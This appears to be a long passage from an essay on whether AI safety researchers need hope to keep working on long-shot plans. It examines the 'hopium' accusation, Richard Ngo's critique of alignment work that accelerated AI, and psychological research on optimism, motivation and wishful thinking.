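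This helps most when the odds are middling. Suppose reasonable people looking at the same results can put the odds up to three times higher or lower than a central estimate. Around 50%, that covers everything from 25% to 75%, so a persistent person can stay fairly hopeful where a cautious one would despair. Around 1%, it covers only 0.3% to 2.9%, so even on the most hopeful reasonable estimate, the plan will probably fail.

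At 1%, however, she may not need special permission to ignore setbacks, because most of them mean so little. Suppose a plan that will eventually work fails eight of its first ten experiments, and a doomed plan fails nine. A single failure then lowers a 1% estimate only to about 0.9%, and she can accept that completely and come back to work the next day. Ten failures in a row would lower it to about 0.3%, and by then another plan might well be better. The danger in persevering with a long shot is that no single small disappointment seems a good enough reason to compare it with the alternatives, so she ought to make the comparison at regular intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

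### Whether anyone can do it

The main objection to this view is that hardly anyone can live by it. Ruby doubts that many people can stay motivated by something they give very low odds. He recalls a post, which he can't place, where Yudkowsky claimed that he could work hard on a plan he felt had less than a 70% chance but that most people could not. Perhaps the most telling case is Soares, who in 2014 accepted the argument and was used to working hard, but still thought he did better with a false deadline.

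Another commenter on the forum wrote that they wouldn't bother if they truly felt there was a 99.5% chance of death. They needed to believe that the right decisions and technical work could improve the odds. This requires much less than a good chance of success, and an honest person can often believe it even when the chance is 1%. If this commenter is typical, low odds discourage people partly because they assume the odds can't be changed.

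Defenders of the view disagree about how far others can learn it. Soares treats his kind of confidence as something to practise, and tells readers who find it foreign to try it for a while. Yudkowsky calls his own methods unteachable and approvingly quotes the title of an essay by the writer Ozy, "Other People Might Just Not Have Your Problems". Both could add that a rule can be right even if few people can follow it. Somebody who can't work at full strength on a plan with a 1% chance of success may do better to work at half strength, or on a different problem, than to persuade herself that the chance is 50%.

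It is also hard to tell who has succeeded in making their effort independent of the odds. Personal reports can mislead, so whether people in general work less when they expect to fail is a question for experiments. Ruby worries that many people who say their chance of success is 3% treat it, at gut level, as much higher. He thinks dignity points may lower that risk, because a person can make a plan with better than a 70% chance of earning one and never needs to exaggerate. But that person's effort would still depend on the odds of reaching a goal, though an easier one. A better sign that people mean the 3% is what they have done about the other 97%, such as writing up their failed experiments so that the next person can use them.

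## The charge that hopeful plans are "hopium"

The word "hopium" began as a joke about a real drug. In May 1870 *The Tomahawk*, a British satirical weekly, imagined a campaign against laudanum and named it "The Band of Hope-ium", after the Band of Hope, a temperance society for children. According to Grammarphobia's *Are ‘hopium’ and ‘copium’ nope-iums?* (2026), the word then seems to have disappeared for more than a century. It reappeared in David Chidester's 1988 book on the mass deaths at Jonestown, where he contrasted the practical God of Jim Jones's followers with the gods of people "addicted to the 'hopium' of myth".

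A Way with Words' entry on *hopium* quotes Annie Kaszina, who in November 2004 described the "hopium addict" as someone who neglects their own needs while waiting for a partner to give up drugs, gambling or violence, despite all the evidence that it won't happen. The columnist John Kass used the word in 2008 to mock Barack Obama's supporters. In December 2010 the financial site Zero Hedge applied it to Goldman Sachs's cheerful view of the economy. Know Your Meme counts that article among the earliest uses on the web, though Kaszina's is six years older. Investors now use the word about people who hold on to failing investments. During the 2020 US presidential election, people shared pictures of cartoon characters breathing from tanks labelled "hopium".

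Collins now defines hopium as an imaginary substance taken by people with "an unrealistically optimistic outlook". The related word "copium" is for people who deny a defeat or explain it away, though Merriam-Webster notes that many people came to use it to joke about themselves. The investor and the addict's partner haven't lost yet, but they stay because they are hopeful. Critics of long-shot safety plans mean something similar by "hopium".

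### Accusations in AI safety

Campaigners for a pause in AI development have made some of the bluntest accusations, though not always using the word "hopium". In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), announced that he was joining Anthropic. Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, replied "Sellout" on Twitter, as *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts. On a podcast, she later accused others of selling out, including employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and the podcast's host, Shapira. In *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, Shapira says he objected to her psychoanalysing people but couldn't deny her record of bringing out uncomfortable truths.

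Selling out and taking hopium are different faults. Someone who sells out may take the job for the salary while thinking the plan is poor, but someone on hopium sincerely believes in the plan. Yudkowsky is a strange person to accuse of too much hope, since his odds are among the most pessimistic in the field.

An exchange on LessWrong came closer to the hopium charge. One commenter thought that politics couldn't stop the race to superintelligence, and that his best hope was for somebody to work out how to give such a system good values. A critic who wanted to stop the race called this "post-hoc justification for not even trying to stop something bad". The first commenter answered that he had spent 30 years on problems of this kind and rarely had more than $2,000 in the bank. Money therefore can't explain his hope, but the 30 years of work might, because he would have a strong reason to want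 it to have been worthwhile.

### What the charge claims

The charge is that people need hope to keep working, that this need raises their estimate of their plan's chances, and that the higher estimate keeps money and effort on the plan. Experiments can test the first two claims.

Any of these steps can fail. A researcher may need hope and get it by picturing success, as Ladish does, without changing her estimate. She may also raise her estimate too high without changing what she does, if there is no better plan to switch to.

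Hope could also raise everybody's estimates of technical plans by the same proportion. People would still rank those plans correctly against each other, but they would overrate all of them relative to a treaty to halt AI development. If technical work has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a treaty has a 15% chance, a field that puts the first figure at 30% will fund the less promising option. This may be why the charge appeals to people who campaign for a pause. But campaigners need to keep going too, and they could just as easily triple their estimate of the treaty's chance.

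### Ngo's version

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives the fullest recent version of the charge in *What just happened?*. He argues that alignment researchers greatly sped up AI over the past decade in the name of making it safer. He blames the habit of justifying research by its expected effects on the world. There are many ways the future could go, and many ways the past could have gone without a given project, so someone who badly wants to have an impact can usually find a scenario in which their work helps.

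Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to help build a more capable model so that she can run safety experiments on it. She can imagine four equally likely futures, in which helping would change humanity's chance of survival by +0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.6 percentage points, an average of −0.1. If she thinks mainly about the first future, she will expect a gain of 0.4 points, even though everything she says about that future may be true.

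Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument. If something that AI progress depends on, such as computer hardware, builds up unused, developers may later exploit it all at once, causing a dangerous jump in capabilities. Some people concerned with safety concluded that faster progress now would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo noticed that they tended to pick the input they wanted to speed up and assume that something else would still limit progress. One person might want to speed up algorithms, another investment and a third public understanding. Any one of them could be right, but if all three inputs speed up, little remains to limit progress.

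Ngo includes himself among the people who accepted bad arguments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a possible hardware overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would have increased the supply of hardware. He now thinks he was "flinching away" from the possibility that Altman didn't mean what he said. He also found that he had once voted strongly against a post criticising the community's attitude to AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

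Sometimes the good intentions behind a project were specific and plausible. In 2021 OpenAI researchers were building WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers a colleague arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch Ngo considers one of the events that most accelerated AI.

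The people in this account needed to believe that their own work mattered, but not necessarily that humanity would survive. Some of them also wanted money, prestige or closeness to power. The estimate most at risk of bias is therefore how much difference a person's work makes. Ngo's charge can apply as much to a researcher who gives humanity a 2% chance of survival as to an optimist.

Ngo is more cautious about the consequences, saying he can't reliably work out whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is confident only that great power can't be trusted to people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, or to communities that fail to hold them accountable. He thinks the alignment community failed in this way because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people and too willing to assume good faith.

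### Incentives and beliefs

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to behave better. In the comments on *What just happened?*, he recalled a retreat in early 2023 at which his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable. The group published nothing about them and went on with other work. Nobody gives people credit for what they decide not to do, and the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit added that Daniel Kokotajlo had become known for his integrity by leaving OpenAI and warning about it, while a wiser Kokotajlo who had never joined might have gone unnoticed.

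John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, agreed with the facts but thought Kulveit's account was missing a mood. Wentworth could probably earn ten times as much by making AI more capable, but he would much rather not die. He accepted that risky trade-offs sometimes make sense, but when people weigh one without feeling how bad the downside is, he suspects they are looking for an excuse to do something prestigious and profitable. Soares thinks grimness is useless for judging the state of the world, but Wentworth wants people to feel some of it when they make a decision like this.

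Kulveit doubted that most people could keep this up. He thought people don't clearly separate their beliefs from their wants. Few decide to help kill everyone for a lot of money, he wrote, but their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because it only helps them find cleverer justifications. He knew perhaps tens of people who could resist as Wentworth does. Others resist by letting fear of doom overrule everything else they want, which he thought was unhealthy and bad for their research. He would rather change the incentives than ask people to keep sacrificing themselves.

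Another reader objected that not everyone rationalises, since Wentworth evidently didn't. Kulveit's claim was about most people, so one exception doesn't disprove it. His evidence is what he has seen in people around him, and he gave no figures for how often their beliefs shifted after they took a job.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge), found one version of Ngo's argument compelling. Marks said he was following much the same policy as earlier researchers such as Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, and would have made the same choices. He accepted that he should change that policy if it had made things worse, and he didn't intend to argue that this time would be different. But he wanted the benefits counted too. He noted that current systems could be doing much more damage than they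 are, and that people can still read a rough account of their reasoning. He thought things could have gone a lot worse without the researchers Ngo criticises.

Ngo replied that this would mean judging what would have happened otherwise, which he thinks nobody can do reliably. He cared more about how much people had been rationalising, and he also thought many of the things that had gone better than expected were luck. They disagreed partly because Marks was asking whether the work had helped, while Ngo was asking whether the people doing it would have noticed if it hadn't.

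Marks checked his motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his results. If he would, he reasoned, he couldn't be doing the work mainly to help Anthropic win. He then admitted that he had been publishing less, which he said might be a bad sign. Some of the unpublished work was mundane, some involved company secrets, and some would have made competitors' models more valuable.

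### Despair can be comforting too

The same three steps can also make people too pessimistic. People may need relief from uncertainty, or a reason to stop, and that need may lower their estimate of the odds until no plan seems worth the effort. Ruby admitted to feeling this temptation. Someone who has settled on a 0% chance of success never has to wonder whether they should have worked last weekend. Someone surrounded by people who seem too relaxed may also exaggerate the danger to compensate.

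Pessimists often say they would be relieved to be wrong, but Violet Hour, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this is true only up to a point. Someone who has forecast doom would presumably be glad if things turned out well and the forecast still looked reasonable for its time. It is less clear that they would welcome evidence that it was unreasonable all along. A researcher who has spent ten years on a method for detecting deception is in the same position when someone finds a flaw she should have seen at the start.

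Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accused pessimists, particularly Yudkowsky and Soares, of telling stories that no evidence could refute. They had a motive of their own, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, and they published the essay on its website in reply to critics who said the company's work would destroy the world. That motive doesn't affect whether their complaint about evidence is right.

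### What a motive shows

A belief may be true even if people have a motive for holding it or argue for it badly. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* takes a sceptic's view and argues that the usual reasons for recent optimism are inadequate, because a model that is nice and can discuss moral philosophy might still become dangerous after much more training. But the writer suspects that something about recent AI progress justifies more optimism, even if the optimists haven't explained it well.

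A motive does affect how much outsiders should learn from an expert's opinion. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a plan is sound. A neutral expert would endorse 80% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones, so her endorsement should raise the outsider's estimate to 50%. An expert who needs to believe in the plan might endorse 95% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones, so her endorsement should raise it only to about 23%. Her motive makes her endorsement very weak evidence, but it gives the outsider no reason to lower the estimate below 20%. If she rejects the plan, the estimate should fall to about 6%, the same as if the neutral expert had rejected it.

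People with an interest in a plan deserve the most attention when they speak against it. Marks, who works on scalable oversight at an AI company, conceded that the overhang arguments now look bad or half-baked. An outsider can learn more from that concession than from his general defence of alignment work. Researchers' motives hardly matter when they have published an argument that others can check. They matter more for long-shot plans, because those estimates depend heavily on personal judgement, which others can't check.

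Ngo sometimes infers a motive from behaviour that has an innocent explanation. Some researchers had argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then scaled up language models and added reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. Marks replied that training on human ratings was the right first step, because nobody could tell whether a more sophisticated method was better without first studying the simple one. A sincere researcher might therefore have done the same. Ngo's stronger evidence is that researchers mostly didn't move on to the more sophisticated methods. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do principled research on them, and neither got far.

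### Telling hope from honest disagreement

A hopeful estimate and an honest one can match until new evidence arrives, so an observer has to watch how people respond to news. Suppose a good result should double a plan's odds and a bad result should halve them. A hopeful researcher counts good results in full but bad ones at half strength, so it takes two bad results to cancel one good one. After ten results of each kind, her estimate will have risen from 5% to about 63%, when it should still be 5%. The estimate of someone with the opposite habit would have fallen from 5% to less than 0.2%. Both could do this without ignoring a result or saying anything obviously unreasonable.

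Researchers are sometimes right to respond unevenly to good and bad results, since a success on a small model may be weak evidence while a failure is strong evidence. An observer can check this only if the researcher said beforehand how much each result would count. Karnofsky introduces the hopeful scenarios in *Success without dignity* by saying that he and others could easily name ways the scenarios might fail. This is a good sign, but it commits him to less than naming a result that would halve his estimate. Ngo asks people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when events disprove one. He argues that if Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly discussed an intention not to advance the frontier, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began to do so.

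Estimates that rise with a person's stake are another warning sign, but an observer can easily misread them. Suppose half the researchers in a field give a plan a 20% chance of success and half give it 2%, and the optimists are four times as likely to take jobs working on it. The plan's staff will give it 16.4% on average, compared with 11% across the field, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person's estimates before and after taking the job avoids this problem. Even then, a rise may reflect something they learned on the job. It is more suspicious if their estimates also rise on questions the job taught them nothing about, such as whether rival companies will hold back.

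An observer can also watch what a researcher does when one of her reasons fails. Suppose she supports building larger models because of the overhang argument, and then soaring hardware spending defeats it. If she now says that safety experiments need larger models, she may have had both reasons all along, and her earlier writing should show this. If the second reason appears only after the first fails, and a third only after the second fails, the conclusion probably came first. Another test is to describe a rival's plan to her in the words she uses for her own. If she asks the rival for five replications but accepts her own result after one, she is being hopeful or loyal, and her estimate is not a good guide to the plan.

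People often take personal sacrifice as a reason to trust someone on these questions. Giving up a large salary, or deciding to stop saving for retirement as Soares did, suggests that a researcher is sincere and unlikely to be motivated by simple greed, but it isn't evidence that she is right. It also gives her a stronger reason to avoid checking whether her plan could work, because the more she has given up for it, the more it would hurt to find out that it never had a chance.

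## Do people work less when they think they will probably fail?

The hopium charge starts from the claim that people need hope to keep working. The evidence for this so far is mostly what Ladish, Ruby and others noticed in themselves and the people around them. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* describes people who see no decent chance of success as either lying in bed all day with paralysing depression or spending a big technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. Depression that severe leaves people unable to work on anything, whereas those who take the salary have only moved their effort elsewhere, which may be reasonable if they are right about the odds.

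### Expected success and value

Many psychological theories treat motivation as how likely people think success is, multiplied by how much they value it. If either is zero, so is the motivation. According to these theories, someone who values success equally in both cases should be fifty times as motivated by a plan with a 50% chance of success as by one with a 1% chance.

In 1957 the American psychologist John Atkinson made the value of success depend on its probability. People take more pride in doing something difficult, so he set the value at one minus the probability. In his model, motivation is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. The product is highest at even odds, at 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at a 10% chance and to about 0.01 at 1%, which is 4% of the maximum. A task that is 99% likely to succeed would motivate people just as little.

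For people who fear failure more than they want success, Atkinson's curve is inverted. They most want to avoid tasks with even odds, and they prefer ones that are either very easy or nearly impossible, because failing at a nearly impossible task brings little shame. Somebody might therefore choose a long-shot plan out of fear of failure, and this would be hard to detect because they would look fearless.

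Atkinson was writing about pride in achievement, though, and people who want to prevent eight billion deaths have a reason to succeed that doesn't depend on how difficult it is. A researcher whose plan has a 1% chance of working can still choose experiments that have about an even chance of giving a clear answer. If Atkinson is right, she will work harder when she thinks about the next experiment than when she thinks about the plan.

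The product rule also conflicts with the expected-value argument that raising one plan's chance of success from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising another's from 60% to 61%. Under the product rule, the person with the better plan will feel about thirty times as motivated. If people do behave this way, they are responding to the chance of success when they should respond to how much their work changes it.

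### Confidence for people who put things off

Overestimating their chance of success can help people who would otherwise put off work they have good reason to do. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) explain this using the example of a person who plans sensibly but gives too much weight to the present when the time comes to act. They write mainly about confidence in one's own ability, but say the same reasoning applies to any uncertainty about whether effort will be worthwhile.

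Suppose a month's work causes a researcher 10 units of discomfort, and success would later bring her 100 units of benefit. When she plans the month, she thinks the work is worth doing if its chance of success is above 10%. On the first morning, the discomfort is immediate and the benefit is still far away, so she counts the benefit at only half its value. She now starts only if the chance is above 20%.

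If the true chance is 30%, she works anyway and doesn't need an inflated belief. If it is 15%, she puts the work off, although she earlier judged it worth doing, and believing the chance was 21% would get her started. If it is 5%, the work isn't worth doing even by her earlier judgment, and the same belief would make her waste the month. An inflated belief therefore helps her only when the true chance is between 10% and 20%.

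For a plan with a 1% chance, false confidence helps this researcher only if success is worth between 100 and 200 times the effort to her. If it is worth less, she shouldn't do the work, and if it is worth more, the honest figure is enough to get her started. The range is wider for people with less willpower. Someone who counts later benefits at a tenth of their value could gain from false confidence when success is worth up to 1,000 times the effort. Even when false confidence helps, a small exaggeration can be enough. If success is worth 150 times the effort, the first researcher only has to believe that the chance is above 1.33%.

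In the same model, some people are better off not finding out their true odds. Suppose the researcher thinks her chance of success is equally likely to be 8%, 15% or 40%, an average of 21%. If she never finds out which it is, she works, and her average gain after subtracting the effort is 11 units. If she finds out, she works only when the chance is 40%, and her average gain is 10. Knowing leaves her slightly worse off because at 15% she would put off work that is worth doing. But if the three possibilities are 2%, 15% and 46%, the average is still 21%, and she gains more by finding out, 12 units against 11. This is because she avoids a project with only a 2% chance.

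People whose average estimate is already too low to get them started are in the opposite position. Bad news can't make them work less, and good news might give them a reason to begin, so Bénabou and Tirole expect them to seek feedback eagerly. If a researcher has stopped working because she thinks her plan has a 1% chance, then on their model she should look for tests that might raise the figure to 5%, even though most of them will disappoint her.

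In the same paper, Bénabou and Tirole discuss people who avoid learning about their abilities by making success harder. In experiments they cite, people with fragile confidence chose to take drugs that impair performance before an intelligence test, so that a poor score would be weak evidence of low ability. Others set goals so ambitious that they are almost sure to fail. A long-shot plan could serve the same purpose, since someone who worked on it would learn almost nothing about their abilities from its failure.

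Deliberately forgetting bad news also makes good news less encouraging later. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people know, at least partly, that their memories are selective. A researcher who remembers only successful experiments can't be sure whether she had no failures or forgot them, so even a truly good record encourages her less. Charles Darwin, whom they quote, wrote down at once any fact that went against his conclusions, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than welcome ones.

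### Confidence that improves performance

People who expect to fail sometimes do worse even when they try just as hard, as when a nervous golfer's hands shake over an important putt. James's climber is another example. Compte and Postlewaite (2004) model this effect in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, using the example of a lawyer who wins more cases when she remembers having won more in the past. She sometimes blames a loss on unusual circumstances and doesn't count it. She therefore remembers a better record than she has, argues more calmly and wins a little more often. But she also overrates her chances and accepts some cases she should refuse.

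The gain is larger than the loss as long as the distortion is small. If she overrates her chances slightly, the only extra cases she takes are ones that were nearly worth taking, so each mistake does little harm, while the added calm helps her in every case. To see how quickly this changes as the distortion grows, suppose a lawyer with no confidence wins 40% of her cases and one with complete confidence wins 50%, with the others in between. A win is worth 1, the cost of a case is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she accepts a case whenever she thinks her chance of winning is higher than the cost.

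| Losses she doesn't count | Chance she believes she has | Her true chance | Average gain per case offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 44.4% | 0.0988 |
| One in five | 50.6% | 45.1% | 0.1000 |
| Half | 63.3% | 46.3% | 0.0929 |

Ignoring a fifth of her losses raises her average gain by about 1%, but ignoring half lowers it by about 6%, even though she wins more often. Compte and Postlewaite prove only that some bias is better than none whenever confidence improves performance, and they warn that large increases in confidence can be very harmful.

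People who have succeeded 1% of the time can't gain much confidence by ignoring their failures. A researcher with that record who ignored half her failures would see a success rate of about 2%, and she would have to ignore 99% of them to see 50%. Someone working on a problem that nobody has ever solved has no successes to remember, so ignoring failures wouldn't raise the rate at all.

In the basic version of the model, the lawyer benefits from her rosy memory, but her exaggerated estimate of her chances only leads her to take bad cases. She would do best if she could remember her wins to stay calm and still use her true record to decide which cases to take. Compte and Postlewaite doubt that people can fully separate the two, because an honest review of the record may bring back forgotten failures. That is a reason to check the record when choosing a plan rather than on the morning of an important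 talk.

Research takes place over many ordinary days, and most of it, unlike a putt, depends little on steady hands. Low mood may matter more. Compte and Postlewaite cite an experiment in which people read aloud 25 statements about themselves, some chosen to make them feel low, and then looked for contradictions in written passages. Those in a low mood consistently found fewer, which is worrying for anyone whose job is to find flaws in arguments. But the experimenters changed people's mood without changing their odds of success, and Soares's picnic suggests that a person may be able to face poor odds without falling into a low mood.

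### Telling people they will do well

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested whether optimism improves performance as much as people think it does. They first asked 80 people what somebody should believe about their own chances of success when the true figure was between 65% and 75%. When the person needed motivation to work hard, participants recommended overestimating the chances by about 8 percentage points. When the person had important decisions to make based on those chances, they recommended overestimating by only about 2 points, which was not significantly different from being accurate. This suggests that most people would want a researcher to be somewhat optimistic while working on a project but accurate when choosing one.

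In the next experiment, 305 participants thought that believing in an 85% chance when the evidence pointed to 70% would help someone by about 3 points, and only if that person had real control over the outcome. They apparently expected discouragement to have a larger effect, since they thought believing in 55% would hurt by almost 10 points.

Tenney and colleagues then tested this by asking 102 people to guess the ages of strangers in photographs. Beforehand, they told a random half that they would probably get 70% right and the other half that they would probably get 30%. The encouraged group expected to score 66% and the discouraged group 44%, but they scored 42.7% and 39.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forty-eight other people, who knew what each group had been told and could win money for accurate predictions, expected the groups to score 61% and 47%.

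Trying harder may not help much with guessing ages, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a mathematics test and 203 test-takers. The encouraged group scored 45.3% and the discouraged group 44.0%, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Predictors had expected a gap of more than 12 points. When the researchers ran the experiment again in person at Berkeley, the scores were 54.4% and 54.0%, and predictors there had expected a gap of almost 29 points.

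All three differences favour the encouraged group, so encouragement may have a small effect. Judging by the spread of scores among the 203 test-takers, the true gain in mathematics could be up to about 7 points, but not the 12 that people predicted. In another experiment, described in The Psychologist, published by the British Psychological Society, people used several cues to predict performance. They gave too much weight to optimism and about the right weight to the other cues.

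Most people seem to overestimate the effect of optimism, which is a reason to doubt those who are sure that nobody could work well at low odds. But the test-takers only had to answer ten questions, with no more than 90 seconds for each mathematics problem. They were not deciding whether to come back the next morning, and even the discouraged ones expected to get more than four answers in ten right.

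Persistence is closer to what long-shot workers worry about. In a summary of the research for the University of Utah's David Eccles School of Business, Tenney said that optimism appears to help people keep going, but may improve their performance less than most of them think. That supports part of the case for hope, because a researcher who quits after a year won't solve a problem that takes five. But the value of persistence depends on the plan. A 1995 review, which Bénabou and Tirole quote, found that people with high self-esteem persist longer in the face of obstacles, but also persist at unsolvable tasks.

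### People who do better expecting the worst

Reassurance can make some people perform worse. In the 1980s the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied people they called defensive pessimists, who usually do well but expect to do badly, and who use that expectation to prepare by thinking through what might go wrong. Defensive pessimists who were reassured by an experimenter before a task did worse than those who had heard nothing encouraging.

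Bénabou and Tirole explain defensive pessimism as a defence against coasting. In an exam where everybody above the pass mark gets the same result, a student who feels sure of passing has less reason to study, so she may do better to play down her past successes. Norem and Cantor focused more on anxiety, which defensive pessimists use as a reason to prepare. On both accounts, defensive pessimists expect to fail at things they are good at. But a researcher who gives her plan a 1% chance of success may be right, and she isn't confident enough to coast.

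The finding matters more for how colleagues should talk to one another. Someone who lists all the ways her detector could fail may be preparing to work, and a manager who tells her to cheer up may be interrupting that preparation. Yudkowsky's habit of attacking plans could help people like her and discourage others, which may be why readers of the same post disagreed so much about how it affected them.

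### Hopeful and bleak messages

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether bad news makes people act or give up. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding compared an optimistic message about progress in cutting carbon emissions with a pessimistic one. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and it was less effective than the pessimistic one at motivating them to help cut emissions.

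Good news about a problem can mean that it is being solved without the reader's help or that the reader's own effort would work. Hornsey and Fielding's message was the first kind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso gave the same kind of reason for leaving alignment work, saying that current methods would be enough. Bad news can mean that the danger is great or that nothing will help. People can respond to great danger by working harder, so this study gives little support to the idea that bad news in itself discourages people, and it doesn't show how they respond to "all your plans will fail".

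These studies mostly measure how motivated people say they feel after reading something short. A larger project, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), tested eleven approaches in 63 countries and also measured effort, by offering people a tedious task that paid for planting trees. Material designed to arouse negative emotions did most to make people share information about climate change, but none of the eleven approaches made people do more of the tedious task, and several made them do less.

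Results about the public are also a weak guide to researchers. Someone who reads an alarming article loses little by doing nothing, while a researcher has a job, colleagues and several years of work in the field. She can keep working out of habit or for the salary after she loses hope.

### Pessimists who work on AI safety

AI safety researchers are evidence that people can be pessimistic about solving a problem and still work on it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes an early 2024 survey of about 125 of them by AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. The respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing projects covered most of the approaches that might work. They had still chosen to work in the field, and 18% were leading or helping to lead an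 organisation in it.

This finding is weaker than it looks because the survey could not include people whom pessimism had already driven away. Suppose 600 people consider joining the field, of whom 100 think it is on track and 500 think it isn't. Half of the optimists join and stay, but only 15% of the pessimists do. The field then has 50 optimists and 75 pessimists, so a survey of everyone in it would find that 60% are pessimists, even though pessimism made people less than a third as likely to work on the problem.

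The bias can also go in the opposite direction. People who think the field is on track may see no need to join it, so pessimism could bring in researchers. AE Studio also found that alignment researchers score well above the general population in neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and other negative emotions. Berg and colleagues suggest that this trait may help draw people to AI safety, though it might also put them off bold and risky work. A single survey of people already in the field can't show which of these effects is larger.

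Disagreeing that the field is "on track" is also much less pessimistic than giving one's own plan a 1% chance. A person could disagree and still think there was a 40% chance of success, or expect the field to improve. The researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) within the next five years, so many of them probably thought there was time to change course. Only about 40% of them had been in the field for two years or more, so most had not yet had time to become discouraged gradually.

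The researchers' preferences about what to work on may be better evidence about motivation. They were most excited about evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do, and interpretability, the study of how systems work inside. They were least excited about theoretical approaches. Berg and colleagues suspect that people like the first two because they bring direct, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. If so, long odds on the whole problem may push people towards the parts where they expect to succeed, rather than make them work less, which is roughly what Atkinson would predict.

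This is only a suspicion, and the company has a stake in it because it promotes neglected approaches to alignment. Researchers may also prefer evaluations because they think evaluations will help. But an example shows the possible harm. Suppose ten researchers each choose between two projects. The safer one has a 60% chance of a publishable result, which would add 0.01 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. The riskier one has a 5% chance of a result that would add 0.5 points. In expectation, the safer project adds 0.006 points and the riskier one adds 0.025. If all ten choose the safer project, they give up about three-quarters of the expected benefit, however hard they work.

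Ladish gives the clearest report of lost motivation, about a leading alignment researcher who was worn down by Yudkowsky's pessimism. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish praised Yudkowsky's skill at finding the ways plans fail and wanted him to keep doing it. But he complained that this doesn't motivate people to come up with good plans, and he thought the resulting lack of motivation was a real threat to humanity's chances. Constant criticism of people's plans can discourage them whatever the odds, so this researcher may have needed some sign that a good plan would be recognised as one.

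Ladish also doesn't say that the researcher stopped working. Akash reported that some people work hard without feeling good about their plans. Someone whose motivation has suffered may get less done in the same hours, or get as much done and enjoy it less, and only getting less done would count against honest odds.

### Years at long odds

Researchers would have to follow a group for years to find out whether honest pessimism wears people down. They could ask everyone for their estimates at the start, then record who leaves, where they go and how much work the others do. Interviews with those who left would help separate people who despaired from people who found a better use for their time. The laboratory results put an upper limit on how much encouragement improves performance on a short test, but they don't show how much it helps someone in the fourth year of a plan that shows no sign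 of working.

A small loss of effort is worth accepting for an accurate estimate, but a large one may not be. Suppose a researcher working at full strength adds 0.1 percentage points a year to humanity's chance of survival, and that knowing her plan's true odds slows her down by a fifth. She would then add only 0.08 points. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that a plan twice as good becomes available, and that she would switch to it only if she had judged her own plan honestly. Her expected contribution if she knows the true odds is then 0.104 points, slightly more than the 0.1 she would add if she believed in the old plan and never considered another.

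If knowing the honest odds halved her effort, she would add only 0.065 points, and the false belief would do more good. With these numbers, the two do equal good when the honest odds reduce her effort by about 23%. A researcher could get some idea of her own figure by recording her hours and her estimate of the odds for a year, then checking whether she works less in the months after bad news.

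## Does the wish to keep going raise people's estimates?

If low odds reduce a researcher's effort, she has a reason to want better odds. The second step in the hopium charge is that such wants change what people believe. Psychologists have studied whether this happens since the 1930s.

The evidence that wishes shape beliefs is much stronger for some beliefs than for others. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) distinguish wishful thinking about the future from motivated reasoning in general, for which they find the evidence compelling. People who do badly on a test decide that it was a poor test, and people who hear that research has bad news for them find the research less convincing. They run little risk of being proved wrong about such things, whereas someone predicting the next card does run that risk, which may keep her honest.

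A researcher's estimate of a long-shot plan's chances is a prediction, but she may never find out whether it was right, so it could be as easy to distort as an opinion about a test.

### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Hope is only one possible explanation for the Hoover voters' mistake. A voter who heard mostly good things about Hoover may have both liked him and expected him to win for that reason, and some people come to favour whoever they think will win. Similarly, a student who learned about alignment from enthusiasts for one method may both like the method and rate it highly, without any wishful thinking.

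Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only studies in which the experimenters varied which outcome people wanted. They also left out outcomes that people could influence, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and is right to expect a better result. Seventeen reports qualified.

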